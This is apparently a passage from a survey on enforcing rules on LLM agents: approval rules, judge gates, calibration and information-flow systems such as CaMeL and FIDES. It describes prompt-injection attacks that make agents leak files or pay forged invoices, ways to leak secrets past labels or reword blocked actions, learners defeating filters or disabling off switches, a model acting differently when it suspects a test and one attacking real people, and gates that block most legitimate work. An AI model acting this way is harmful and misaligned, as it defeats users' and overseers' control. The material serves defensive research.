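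Rules that check an agent's history can also enforce approvals. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) offers five reusable rules, each requiring an earlier recorded approval before one kind of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, committing money, sending data out or operating devices. In their generic form, these rules would let a morning approval to pay an electrician $40 also authorize sending $400 to a stranger that afternoon. A more precise version ties each approval to a particular object and a limited period.

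FORGE guarantees that no denied action takes effect, provided that every relevant action passes through its monitor and that the recorded facts are accurate.

### What history rules cost

Palumbo and colleagues compared agents with and without FORGE in several settings. Each cell of the table gives the figure without FORGE first, then the figure with it.

| Test | Violations or successful attacks | Task success | Average time |
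|---|---|---|---|
| **Secret files** | 5 of 5 → 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 → 5 of 5 | 5.3 s → 7.6 to 11.1 s |
| **Drug safety** | 40 → 0 | 15 of 15 → 15 of 15 | 59.4 s → 67.3 s |
| **Airline service** | – | 74.7% → 81.5% | 67.1 s → 70.7 s |
| **Retail service** | – | 86.3% → 87.4% | 63.8 s → 63.6 s |
| **Planted instructions** | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% | 5.9 s → 7.7 s |

In the secret-files test, an outside document told the agent to email top-secret plans to an attacker. Without FORGE, the agent leaked the plans in all five trials, despite an explicit instruction not to leak data. In the drug-safety test, agents needed a supervisor's approval in each session before looking up drug labels. Without FORGE, they made 40 lookups without approval. With FORGE, they were blocked, asked for approval and tried again, which accounts for the extra time. The decisions themselves are quick, with a median time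 of under a millisecond in the airline test.

In customer service, enforcement improved task success because an agent that breaks the airline's rules usually also fails the customer's task. On airline tasks where FORGE blocked at least one action, the success rate rose by 31 percentage points. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's success rate on airline tasks fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

The last row comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant does banking, travel and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the text that its tools return. The rules here guard against an attack rather than describe how to do the task properly, and they also block much legitimate work. Palumbo and colleagues also tried a coarser rule that forbids any consequential tool call once untrusted text has reached the model. It reduced successful attacks only slightly further, to 0.6%, and task success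 dropped to 33.2%. A simple filter, in which a language model chooses the permitted tools based on the user's request, kept task success at 73.4% but let 3.1% of attacks through.

Most of the attacks that still worked against FORGE caused harm through the assistant's final answer to the user, which FORGE did not check in this test.

### Who writes the rules

An expert who writes rules by hand can describe exactly what should happen, and a single rule may cover many situations. In the household-robot test, a rule about what the robot may pour liquids onto covered 96 of the 250 risky situations. But someone has to think of every important case, and a company's rules may run to hundreds of lines of ordinary prose.

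A language model can write some of the rules. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 to write AgentSpec rules. For the household robot, 95.6% of the actions that its rules flagged were unsafe, but the rules caught only 71% of the unsafe actions. Some rules were too narrow, such as one for protecting configuration files that covered only the files mentioned in the examples. Others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Someone who noticed these errors could easily correct them by hand.

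*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that translates a company's policy documents into code before the agent starts work. Before each tool call, this code checks whether the call follows the policy. People can inspect and test the code in advance, whereas a model that rereads the documents at every call may interpret the same sentence differently each time. The paper describes its results on airline tasks as encouraging but preliminary.

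Palumbo and colleagues warn that a model compiling a document into rules may leave out a clause, add an unsupported rule or misstate a condition. They recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the document. The document itself may also be ambiguous. If the user writes "don't pay anyone more than $500 a day without asking me", a translator might apply the $500 limit to each recipient separately or to all of them together, and which one the user meant can't be determined during enforcement.

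A system can also learn its rules from records of past runs, as AgentGuardian does. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), which describes AgentGuardian, notes that learned rules can cover new patterns of attack but lack the guarantees of fixed ones.

### Duties as well as prohibitions

A user who approves a payment to the plumber and rejects one to the electrician expects the assistant to make the first and not the second. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore tests these two requirements separately. The assistant must complete every approved action within a set period, provided the action is still possible and authorised, and it must never carry out a rejected action, even if it later reverses the effect.

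Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, present a rule language that has duties, waivers and priorities between rules, along with permissions and prohibitions. In one example, an agent may not make a high-value payment by itself. If it presents an approval from a named treasury authority, a higher-priority rule permits the payment. That permission carries a duty to file a report with the US financial authorities within 15 days, but another rule waives the duty if the recipient is exempt.

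The prototype reaches each decision in under 10 milliseconds, although it only simulates checking credentials. It registers the duty before the agent receives the payment result, so the agent cannot prevent the duty from arising. It then tracks the deadline and raises an alarm if the agent misses it. It cannot make the agent file the report, just as Schneider's enforcer could not make the seller provide the service.

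Sometimes the enforcer can carry out the duty itself. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a checker for in-car assistants that estimates the car's state after the assistant's proposed actions. If that state would break a rule, the checker produces actions to correct it. For example, if the windows must be shut while the air conditioning runs, and the assistant proposes switching it on with the windows open, the checker would add a command to close them. This is practical when the remedy is a simple command, but it would be harder to produce a truthful financial report this way.

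When the agent has to carry out a duty itself, the enforcer needs a reliable way to tell whether the duty is done. *TraceGrant* (2026) keeps a ledger in which each duty is pending, active, verified or waived. A duty becomes active when its prerequisites are complete. It becomes verified when the system has accepted evidence or a valid tool result, such as a receipt from the reporting service.

### Misses and false blocks

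The rules so far depend on facts a program can look up, but the rule on personal data also needs a judge. The judge's miss rate is the share of violations it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of permitted actions it stops.

Ray uses a simulated judge to show how much false blocks increase as the miss rate falls. Permitted actions receive scores from a bell curve centred on 0, and violations receive scores from one centred on 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. Ray's gate blocks every action whose score reaches the threshold. The following values come from these two curves.

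| Threshold | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **1.66** | 20% | 5% |
| **1.22** | 10% | 11% |
| **0.86** | 5% | 20% |
| **0.17** | 1% | 43% |

Plotting the false-block rate against the miss rate for every threshold gives the trade-off curve. Lowering the miss rate from 20% to 10% raises the false-block rate by about 6 percentage points, while lowering it from 5% to 1% raises the false-block rate by about 23.

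Theorem 2 in Ray's paper states that the information available to a gate limits how well it can trade off missed violations against wrongly blocked actions. The best gate calculates the ratio of how likely the evidence would be if the action were a violation to how likely it would be if the action were permitted. It blocks the actions with the highest ratios first, then those with lower ratios until the miss rate is low enough. Combining several judges or adding further processing can't improve on this unless it brings in new information. The theorem applies to a single decision in a setting that the gate does not influence.

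Giving a judge more information helps only if the judge can use it. Ray showed judges 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction behind one call came from the user, who had the authority to give it, and the instruction behind the other came from a tool's output. A judge that sees only the calls cannot tell them apart. When Ray also provided the source of the instruction, a judge based on a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised call a higher score in 116 pairs. A judge based on a 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108.

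The accuracy of real judges varies greatly from one task to another. On a small set of hand-picked tool calls, the 7-billion-parameter judge missed about 6% of violations, with 3% false blocks. On a harder set, made up of instructions from AgentDojo without any context, a judge based on Gemma-2-9B reduced misses to 1% only by blocking 78% of the legitimate instructions. Llama Guard 3, a widely available safety classifier, missed 15% of violations on the first set and 46% on the second, with about 10% false blocks on both. A designer therefore needs to test a judge on the kind of violation it is supposed to catch.

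### Small error rates in long tasks

A judge that misses one violation in ten may sound good enough if violations are rare. Suppose 1% of the assistant's proposals break the rule and the judge misses 10% of those. The chance that a given step produces a violation is then 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001. If q is the share of proposals that break the rule, β is the miss rate and the H steps of a task are independent, the chance of at least one violation during the task is

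1 − (1 − qβ)^H

For 100 steps this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. For 1,000 steps it is about 63%.

The judge would have to miss no more than about 0.1% of violations to reduce the risk over 1,000 steps to 1%. The simulated judge could reach that rate only by blocking 72% of permitted actions.

The simulated judge would also block many permitted actions. At the threshold where it misses 10% of violations, it would stop about 9 real violations and about 110 permitted actions in every 1,000 proposals. If the fallback is to ask the user, more than nine in ten requests will concern permitted actions, and the user may soon start approving them without reading. Kaptein and colleagues warn of this risk. They suggest asking only when a rule has already flagged something in the agent's history, and showing the reviewer what was flagged.

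The formula depends heavily on the assumption that steps are independent. If the judge overlooks the same kind of message every time, its misses may be concentrated in a few tasks, which would make the share of tasks with at least one violation lower than the formula gives. The risk is higher if the assistant rewords a blocked email and tries again. If each new version independently has a 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten versions will pass.

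### Why blocking changes the later proposals

An easy way to test a gate is to record an assistant working without one, then run the judge over the recordings and note which actions it would have blocked. This measures how well the judge classifies those actions, but not how the assistant would have responded to a block, since nothing was blocked during the recordings.

Ray proves with a small example that the missing information can matter. Assistants A and B each make two proposals, and the judge gives every proposal the same score. The first proposal breaks the rule half the time. If the gate allows it, the second is always harmless, so recordings of the two assistants without a gate look alike. If the gate blocks the first proposal, A's second is harmless, but B's second breaks the rule half the time.

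If the designer wants no violations at all, the gate has to block the first proposal from either assistant, because the score doesn't help. With A, it can allow the second proposal, so it blocks an average of half a permitted action per task. With B, it has to block the second proposal too, which raises the average to one. The designer can't tell from the original recordings and scores which assistant is in use.

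If the designer has an accurate finite-state model of how the assistant responds to blocks, Theorem 3 gives a way to compute the best gate. That gate's decisions depend on what is likely to happen after a block as well as on whether the current proposal breaks the rule. In a two-step example, a blocked proposal leads to a second one, which gets the same score whatever the first one scored. The second proposal has a 60% chance of being a violation if the first had a high score and a 2% chance if the first had a low one. With a 5% limit on the risk of a violation, a gate that stored the first score blocked an average of 0.55 permitted proposals per task, compared with 0.86 for a gate that used only the current score and the step number.

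Nobody has such a model of a real language-model agent, so Ray also tested an agent directly. The agent, a language model with 7 billion parameters, ran through 949 AgentDojo episodes without a gate and then again with each of two gates. The strict gate used a 3-billion-parameter judge, and the lenient one used a 7-billion-parameter judge and a higher threshold.

| | No gate | Strict gate | Lenient gate |
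|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool calls stopped** | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| **Successful attacks** | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| **Tasks completed** | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The strict gate prevented most attacks, but it did so by stopping nearly four in five calls. In the 560 episodes with office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate. The strict gate still stopped 85% of the calls there and reduced task success from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lenient gate did little harm, but its overall effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance.

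The agent was weak by current standards and completed only a quarter of its tasks even without a gate, so the percentages may not carry over to better agents. The results also cover only two combinations of judge and threshold, so they don't show that every judge has to block this much.

A second experiment compared results with and without each gate on the same 389 episodes, taken from the parts of the benchmark where attacks sometimes worked. The strict gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only with the gate. The lenient gate prevented 29, but 22 succeeded only with it. Ray concludes that blocking one action can lead the agent to take others that allow a different attack to work. Chance may account for some of these cases, because the agent's behaviour varied between experiments even without a gate. In these episodes, 45 attacks succeeded without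 a gate in the first experiment and 38 in the second.

Developers therefore need to test the agent with the gate running, and to measure completed tasks as well as prevented attacks. The tests also have to use the final product's refusal messages, since an agent may respond differently to "blocked" than to "over today's limit, ask the user".

### What a calibration certificate assumes

A designer can choose the threshold from examples of known violations in a way that comes with a statistical guarantee. The method is called conformal calibration. Suppose the designer has n known violations, the task has H steps, and the acceptable risk of a violation per task is δ. The judge scores the examples, and the designer sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position

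(n + 1) × δ / H

rounded down. With 99 examples, a single step and a 5% limit, this is the fifth-lowest score.

Theorem 4 in Ray's paper shows that the average risk per task then stays within δ, whatever the distribution of the scores. The proof adds up the risks of the separate steps, so the steps do not have to be independent.

The guarantee may require many examples. For a task of 100 steps and a limit of 5%, the risk per step has to stay below 0.05%, so the designer needs at least 1,999 known violations. With fewer, the position rounds down to zero and the gate blocks every action, which satisfies the certificate but makes the assistant useless. In Ray's tests, the data contained too few violations even for a 5% limit on single steps, and the calibrated gate blocked every action for all 23 judges. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids dividing the limit by the number of steps, but the designer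 then needs complete tasks that resemble those in actual use.

The main assumption is that the known violations are exchangeable with the ones the assistant will propose in use, as if someone had shuffled both groups together and picked the examples at random. An update to the model or a new kind of personal data could break this assumption. The gate could also break it if the assistant responds to a refusal by wording its next message differently from anything in the examples. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of examples, so a designer who happens to collect an unrepresentative set may get a threshold that lets through more than δ.

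Manipulated input weakens the certificate further. If someone can alter the judge's input text, the judge may miss more violations than it did during calibration, and by Theorem 5, the guaranteed limit loosens with every step of the task. A designer can compensate by setting a stricter threshold, but only if they have a reliable upper bound on how much the manipulation can raise the miss rate. The transfer cap and the revocation rule do not have this weakness because their checks do not use the judge.

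## Restricting what an agent can perceive

A stranger's email to the user can reach both the assistant and the judge that checks the assistant, and neither will catch every trick. An input rule can limit what the email affects, however persuasive it is. FORGE lets the model read the email, then blocks actions tainted by it. Other systems intervene earlier by keeping the email from the model that makes the plan.

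### Four operations on an input

A designer can remove information, reduce its detail, label it with its source, or let the agent read it without acting on it.

| Operation | What the designer specifies | Where the enforcer applies it |
|---|---|---|
| **Remove** | Which sources or fields to leave out, and for which tasks | Before the text enters the model's context |
| **Reduce detail** | The permitted form of the answer, such as yes or no | At the output of the program or model that reads the original |
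| **Label** | Who wrote the data, who may read it, and how labels combine | When a tool returns the data, and at every later step that uses it |
| **Read but not act on** | Which actions, or parts of an action, need a trusted source | At the tool call |

The assistant doesn't need the rest of the inbox to pay one invoice, so an enforcer can leave it out. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a less strict form of removal in a Microsoft system called FIDES. FIDES stores an untrusted email in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name, so the planner can forward the email without reading it.

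The bank tool could reduce detail by answering "enough" or "not enough" instead of giving the balance. FIDES does something similar with text. A separate model without tools reads the email, and the software restricts its answer to a format the planner chose beforehand. An answer picked from n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a choice among eight categories carries at most three. A stranger may be able to change which category is chosen, but cannot fit a new instruction into the answer.

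A label needs more detail than "private". *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) registers each sensitive record with its owner, category, text and permitted recipients. The designer also has to decide what happens when the agent combines two records. Under Costa and colleagues' scheme, only people who may read both originals may read the result, and anyone who could have written either original counts as a possible author. If the user's doctor may read the lab report but not the calendar, and the user's partner may read the calendar but not the lab report, neither may receive a message that draws on both.

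Rules that let an agent read something without acting on it can set different restrictions for different parts of an action. For example, FIDES can require a message's recipient to come from a trusted source while allowing the message itself to contain a summary of a web page.

### Following a forged invoice

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the plumber's invoice that arrived today. A stranger posing as the plumber has sent an email asking for $400 to be paid into a new account. The daily cap would not stop this payment, because the new account has received nothing so far.

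CaMeL, which Debenedetti and co-authors at Google DeepMind and elsewhere presented in 2025, handles the request with two language models and an interpreter, the program that carries out the plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design. The first model receives the user's request but no emails, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. In simplified form, it might be:

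```
emails  = read_inbox("today")
invoice = ask_reader("Find the plumber's account and amount", emails)
transfer(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

The interpreter runs the first line and attaches a label to the emails, recording that they came from outside and who may read them. In the second line, a quarantined model reads the emails. It has no tools and can only return values, here the stranger's account number and the figure 400, so the stranger has influenced two variables but not the plan. The interpreter stores both values with the label of the email they came from.

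The third line is a call to make the payment. Before calling the bank, the interpreter runs the rule for transfers, which checks the arguments' labels as well as their values. The account number is labeled untrusted, so the interpreter blocks the call.

If the user had asked only for a summary of the inbox, the plan would have contained no transfer, and the email could not have added one. The label check matters when the plan already includes the kind of action the attacker wants.

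The check would also refuse a genuine invoice, since the plumber's emails come from outside too. The plan could instead take the account number from the user's saved payees and only the amount from the email. If the rule accepts an untrusted amount for a trusted payee, a forger could still make the user overpay the plumber, but only up to the $500 cap.

CaMeLoT does some of this checking before the plan runs. It turns the plan into a finite-state machine and searches every path for a forbidden step, such as a transfer with a tainted recipient or amount. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planning model, which can revise the plan, perhaps by adding a request for approval. The search covers paths that a real run might never take, so it may reject some harmless plans.

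### Security and completed tasks

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo and compared it with Randori, their own later agent. They ran each of the 16 tasks three times without an attack and three times with each of nine planted attacks. Some of CaMeL's attacked runs did not finish, and the table leaves those out.

| | Tasks completed with GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
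|---|---|---|---|
| **CaMeL, label checks off** | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
| **CaMeL, label checks on** | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 588 |
| **Randori, label checks on** | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 2 of 864 |

Few attacks succeeded even without the label checks, because CaMeL fixes its plan before reading anything untrusted. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the plan would never contain. Fixing the plan did not help when the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, because the planning model wrote a loop that carried out whatever the file said, including any instructions from an attacker.

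Randori completes more tasks because its planner can endorse particular pieces of untrusted data, marking them as trusted in the plan. The planner must do this before it reads any outside data. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, the number of tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 31 to 26. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file. A rule about sources can prevent this only by blocking every payment based on such a file. Without endorsement, the attack on Randori failed.

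With only 16 different tasks, the margins of error on the completion rates are about 19 to 27 percentage points. The large drop in CaMeL's usefulness is better established. On the full AgentDojo benchmark, *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the SecureClaw system let 4 attacks through and completed 59. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) found that CaMeL completed 31% of tasks and took 26.6 seconds per run, about six times as long as the alternatives. All three measurements come from developers of rival systems, who had to adapt CaMeL to their own tests, but the results agree closely.

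### Leaving the label to the model

Telling a model where each piece of text came from and letting it judge what to do would take less work than restricting what it sees. Ray measures how well judges manage this with 123 pairs of tool calls. The calls in each pair are identical except that one follows an instruction from the user and the other an instruction from a tool's output. The calls are the final steps of 97 user tasks and 26 attacks in AgentDojo. A judge earns a point if it rates the unauthorised version as more suspicious, and half a point for a tie.

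The judge based on a 7-billion-parameter model scored 96.7%, getting one pair the wrong way round and tying on six. The judge based on a 3-billion-parameter model scored 56.1%, but that overstates its ability because it tied on most of the pairs and each tie earned half credit. A model with half a billion parameters tied on every pair and so scored exactly 50%. Ray stated the sources correctly and explicitly in every case, so the scores don't show how often these judges would notice an unauthorised instruction in the middle of a real task.

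A program that compares a label with a rule makes no such errors of judgement, but it depends on the label being right. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains why labels are hard to track through a language model. The model may paraphrase or translate an untrusted sentence, or the sentence may affect which tool the model picks later without leaving a visible trace in the text. To be safe, FORGE attaches every label in the model's context to everything the model writes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that every piece of data may then end up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. CaMeL avoids much of this problem by keeping untrusted text out of the planner's context.

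### Learners that are blind by design

Designers can also make a learner ignore some feature of its environment during training, as Q-learning ignores an enforcer that replaces its actions. Langlois and Everitt explain this with a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to what it affects. A learning algorithm has a reason to adapt to an enforcer only if two routes lead from the enforcer to the same reward. On the first, the enforcer changes an action, which changes the reward. On the second, the algorithm responds to the enforcer by producing a different policy, which changes the reward. Q-learning calculates as though every proposed action took effect, so the first route is missing from the problem it solves, and an agent gains nothing in that calculation by hiding from its supervisor.

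Removing the feature from the agent's observations would not have the same effect. Suppose the designers of the warehouse environment made the button that disables the off switch invisible to the agent. A learning algorithm that tries out whole policies and keeps the best would still favour those that happened to take the agent across the button, because they would earn more reward.

Without this blindness, a learner may work against its enforcer. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and co-authors in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter. But a blind agent also ignores damage it does to itself, as in the whisky example, so a robot trained this way would value a rough track as though its wheels would still respond to its commands afterwards.

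### Withholding data about people

A more ambitious proposal is to keep an agent from learning much about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant urge researchers to put more work into advanced systems that do not model human preferences or thinking.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that experts can check an AI's work more reliably if the AI doesn't have a detailed model of them. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and experts find the design convincing. Their approval is good evidence that the design works if the AI knows nothing about what convinces them. If it has a detailed model of them, it may have fitted the design to their judgement at the expense of the passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student preparing for an exam by studying past ones, where a higher score is weaker evidence of how well the student knows the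 subject.

Knowledge of people also makes some failures worse. An agent that wanted to deceive its overseers or break into a secure system would benefit from knowing what mistakes people make. Even without any such aim, a programming error could reverse the sign of the objective, so that the system pursued the opposite of what its designers intended. That would matter much less in a system that solves abstract puzzles than in one with a precise account of what people care about. (Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a detailed model of a person might itself be a mind that can suffer, which is a matter of what happens inside the agent.)

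The case against this restriction is strong, and Kumar and Garrabrant present much of it themselves. People mostly want help with things that involve people, and it is hard to specify exactly what they want without some model of them. Even tasks that seem neutral reveal information about people, since a transit system has to suit human passengers and a puzzle reflects the interests of whoever set it. Systems that model people may also perform better. Oversight makes the restriction harder to maintain, because if people supervise and correct an agent's reasoning, the agent learns about them from the corrections.

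The proposal fits a program that proves theorems far better than one that answers email. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an agent trained in computer-generated worlds would be much less likely to form models of people than one trained on human text and video, and they think designers should choose early which kind to build. An assistant based on a language model has already been trained on human text, but its designer can still withhold particular records, such as a log showing that the user approves almost everything after ten at night. Unlike removing hazardous knowledge from training data, withholding this log would leave the assistant's skills intact and only make it harder to exploit the user's habit.

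### Working out what was hidden

The assistant might still discover the user's habits by noticing how quickly answers come back at different hours. This is the main weakness of any rule that hides information, because related facts often remain visible.

An agent can sometimes work out hidden information by asking questions about it. Suppose a bank tool hides the balance but reports whether the balance would cover a given amount. If the balance is a whole number of dollars below 1,024, the agent can find it with ten well-chosen questions, because each answer halves the range. The designer has to either limit the number of questions or accept only amounts that appear on a real bill.

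Labels can lose track of a secret too. The following program, based on an example from Garby and colleagues, tells a stranger whether the balance is above $10,000:

```
unsure = True
rich = True
if balance > 10000: unsure = False
if unsure: rich = False
if rich: send_email(stranger, "rich")
```

If the balance is above $10,000, the third line runs and CaMeL labels the new value of `unsure` as secret. The fourth line then leaves `rich` unchanged, so it is still true and labeled public, and the email goes out. If the balance is lower, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. The secret escapes because CaMeL labels a variable only when the program changes it, and a high balance leaves `rich` unchanged.

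Garby and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that their own interpreter never lets a secret affect a public result in this way. The guarantee deliberately excludes what an observer may learn from whether the program finishes. A single run reveals little, but CaMeL restarts blocked programs in a loop that its labels do not cover, so an attacker could extract a secret one bit at a time. Costa and colleagues give FIDES a weaker guarantee, which covers direct copying of secrets but not what someone could infer from the agent's choice of actions. They argue that the stronger guarantee would in effect forbid nearly every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything secret.

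Developers have the same trouble hiding from a model that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. A model's belief that it is being tested can also be wrong. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined a model that had attacked real people during a security test, and found that it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that such people were simulated.

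If an agent infers information that a rule hides from it, how much this matters depends on the rule's purpose. If CaMeL's planner guesses that the inbox contains a demand for money, the label check still stops the payment. But a test that works only while the model believes the situation is real has no second safeguard, so it fails if the model guesses that it is being tested.

### Acting on less information

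In theory, extra information never hurts an ideal decision-maker, who can always ignore it. Ray's Theorem 2 states this for gates. Language models are not ideal decision-makers, and they sometimes do better with less information. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a simulated copy of Reddit where attackers had planted instructions in posts. With OpenAI's o4-mini, attacks diverted the agent in 52.8% of runs when it could see the posts and in none when the posts were hidden. Hiding the posts also raised task completion from 36.1% to 63.9%. However, the tasks were easy to do without seeing the posts, because the agent only had to write a comment or upvote a post.

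Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same sequence of actions completes it whatever the hidden data contain. Sending the latest three emails to a colleague is such a task. Working through a to-do list isn't, because the agent has to know what is on the list. In such cases FIDES lets the planner open a hidden variable, but it then treats everything the planner does as influenced by an untrusted source, and the enforcer blocks payments and other consequential actions. In CaMeL, even tasks that look suited to planning in advance require someone to document the format of every tool's output first, because the planner has to write code to parse the output before receiving any (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026).

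Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons of completed tasks make these systems look worse than they are. Many agents without label checks ask a person before every consequential action. When no one was available to approve anything, such an agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia, a later system built on FIDES. The labels let the software act without asking when nothing untrusted has influenced the action. Prudentia's planner is also given the rules and tries to avoid plans that would break them.

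When Prudentia needs a person's approval, it can ask them to approve the data instead of the action. If a trustworthy colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate steps. But a user who skims the email and misses a forged eleventh job also approves that job.

A rule can also make an agent miss a good reason to stop. Suppose the plumber writes an hour later to say the invoice was a mistake. An assistant whose planner never reads email would pay it anyway. The designer could have the quarantined model answer yes or no to whether a later email withdraws the invoice, and let that answer cancel a payment but never start one. A stranger could then use a false email to hold up the payment, but not to redirect it.

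## Restricting an agent's reasoning and self-reflection

An assistant that never receives the log of the user's late-night approvals may still infer that the user approves almost anything after ten o'clock. To prevent this, a designer has to restrict how the agent uses the information it has, and the known ways of doing so are less exact than a transfer cap. Some theorists have proposed such restrictions for AI systems far more capable than today's. Engineers can already read the reasoning that language models write down, and can detect or alter some of what happens inside the network.

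### An AI that does not model minds

*Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes an AI that cannot model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. A genie here is an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for a user, and "behaviorist" refers to the psychologists of B. F. Skinner's time who avoided talking about what went on inside people's heads. The AI could understand metals and engines in full detail, but it would have to predict people from crude regularities, such as "users usually answer within an hour".

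This goes further than withholding data about people, because it also covers what the AI works out for itself. It may cover AI minds too, including its own. The restriction targets four dangers:

- A model of a person might be so detailed that it is itself a conscious being, which the AI could then harm. Arbital calls this mindcrime.
- An AI that understands its programmers well could deceive or manipulate them.
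- An AI that understands its own workings could redesign itself to become more capable.
- An AI might reason about hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, and what it imagines they want could influence it.

Enforcing the restriction would require a test for forbidden models. Arbital's version is a "nonperson predicate", a program that examines a computation and clears it only if it is certainly not a person. The test has to cover every hypothesis the AI might consider and leave no loopholes. It also has to clear enough harmless computations for the AI to do its work.

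The AI's designers would also need a way to detect whenever it models people at all, including when it models something that people partly affect. This includes a great many models. Even a forecast of a town's electricity demand reflects when people come home and start cooking. Someone would have to decide how detailed such a forecast can be before it counts as a model of the residents.

The test must apply to every subprogram the AI writes and every change it makes to itself. Otherwise an AI forbidden to model its user could write a program to "optimise message timing" that does the modelling. The restriction must also hold when the AI reflects on it. For example, the AI might review its performance and find that it predicts the user's replies badly. A learning system normally treats bad predictions as a fault to repair, and the repair here would be to build the forbidden model. Arbital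 lists stability under reflection as a requirement but offers no method for achieving it.

A simpler design would use only known algorithms, rule out self-improvement, and have people approve each new subject the AI wants to model. Arbital suggests that this might largely work if the AI never bypassed the list of approved subjects. But it could require an enormous amount of supervision. If the AI asked to model one new subject involving people every second, it would make 86,400 requests a day. At one minute per request, reviewing them would take 180 people eight hours each day.

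According to Arbital, even if the restriction worked, it would block several obvious ways to teach an AI what people value, or even what they mean by a command, and most of the other problems of controlling such an AI would remain.

The entry also includes an objection, which a second copy of the Arbital page shows is a comment by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano thinks the idea could matter one day but gives two reasons for not working on it yet. First, it would be shocking if people gave up so much usefulness for safety, which would probably take extraordinary coordination and the failure of every more reasonable approach. Second, the restriction doesn't make the problem much easier. If an AI is under control only until it starts thinking about people, he thinks something is deeply wrong with it and will cause trouble sooner or later.

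The first reason is weaker for specialised systems such as theorem provers. The second is harder to answer. A defender could reply, as Kumar and Garrabrant do, that a flawed AI does less damage if it knows little about people. But this defends the restriction as a way to contain an AI that nobody should trust, and gives no reason to build that AI.

### Limiting the plans an agent can form

Another proposal lets the agent think about any subject but limits the shape of its plans. The planner would consider only plans that are short, use few abstract concepts, and affect a small part of the world. As a formula, the agent would

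choose the plan p with the highest value V(p), subject to steps(p) ≤ L, concepts(p) ≤ K and reach(p) ≤ R

where L, K and R are limits set by the designer. The hope is that an agent with imperfect goals would then be unable to form the most dangerous plans but could still do difficult engineering.

Chess programs show how such a limit could work. A program based on tree search tries its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those and so on, and scores the positions it reaches. A programmer who does not understand the scoring can still change the search so that it never considers a move that sacrifices the queen. The program will then never play such a move, even one that would have scored highly.

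Even this rule needs a careful definition. If it forbids only moves that let the opponent take the queen at once, the program may still fall into a trap that loses the queen two moves later. Forbidding every line of play in which the queen is captured would prevent the program from trading queens or sacrificing its own to force checkmate.

The chess programmer knows where to make the change because the search is a separate piece of code. In a language model, planning is spread through billions of numbers set by training. Advocates of the proposal are betting that all sufficiently general intelligences share a structure that includes parts such as concepts, a model of the world and a planning loop. They compare this to the few clean ways to write an interpreter for the programming language Lisp. If they are right, designers could limit the planning loop without understanding everything the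 system knows. Nobody has proved that the shared structure exists, and the advocates acknowledge that they don't yet know which limits would be enough.

Each limit also has gaps. An assistant restricted to three-step plans can finish one, save a note and start another. Even a single step can do lasting damage, such as posting the user's password on a public website. The number of concepts in a plan depends on how the system divides up the world, since "pay through an intermediary" might count as one concept or as five. Causal reach is closest to what a designer cares about, but measuring it requires a reliable forecast of what the plan will do. The agent itself may be best able to make that forecast.

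### Reviewing a plan before the agent acts

For agents built on language models, a more practical option is to let the agent plan freely and then review the plan. The agent framework sends the plan to a fresh instance of a language model, which answers questions such as how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect would be. Further instances estimate how likely each problem is. If the estimates exceed a threshold, the agent must revise the plan or ask a person.

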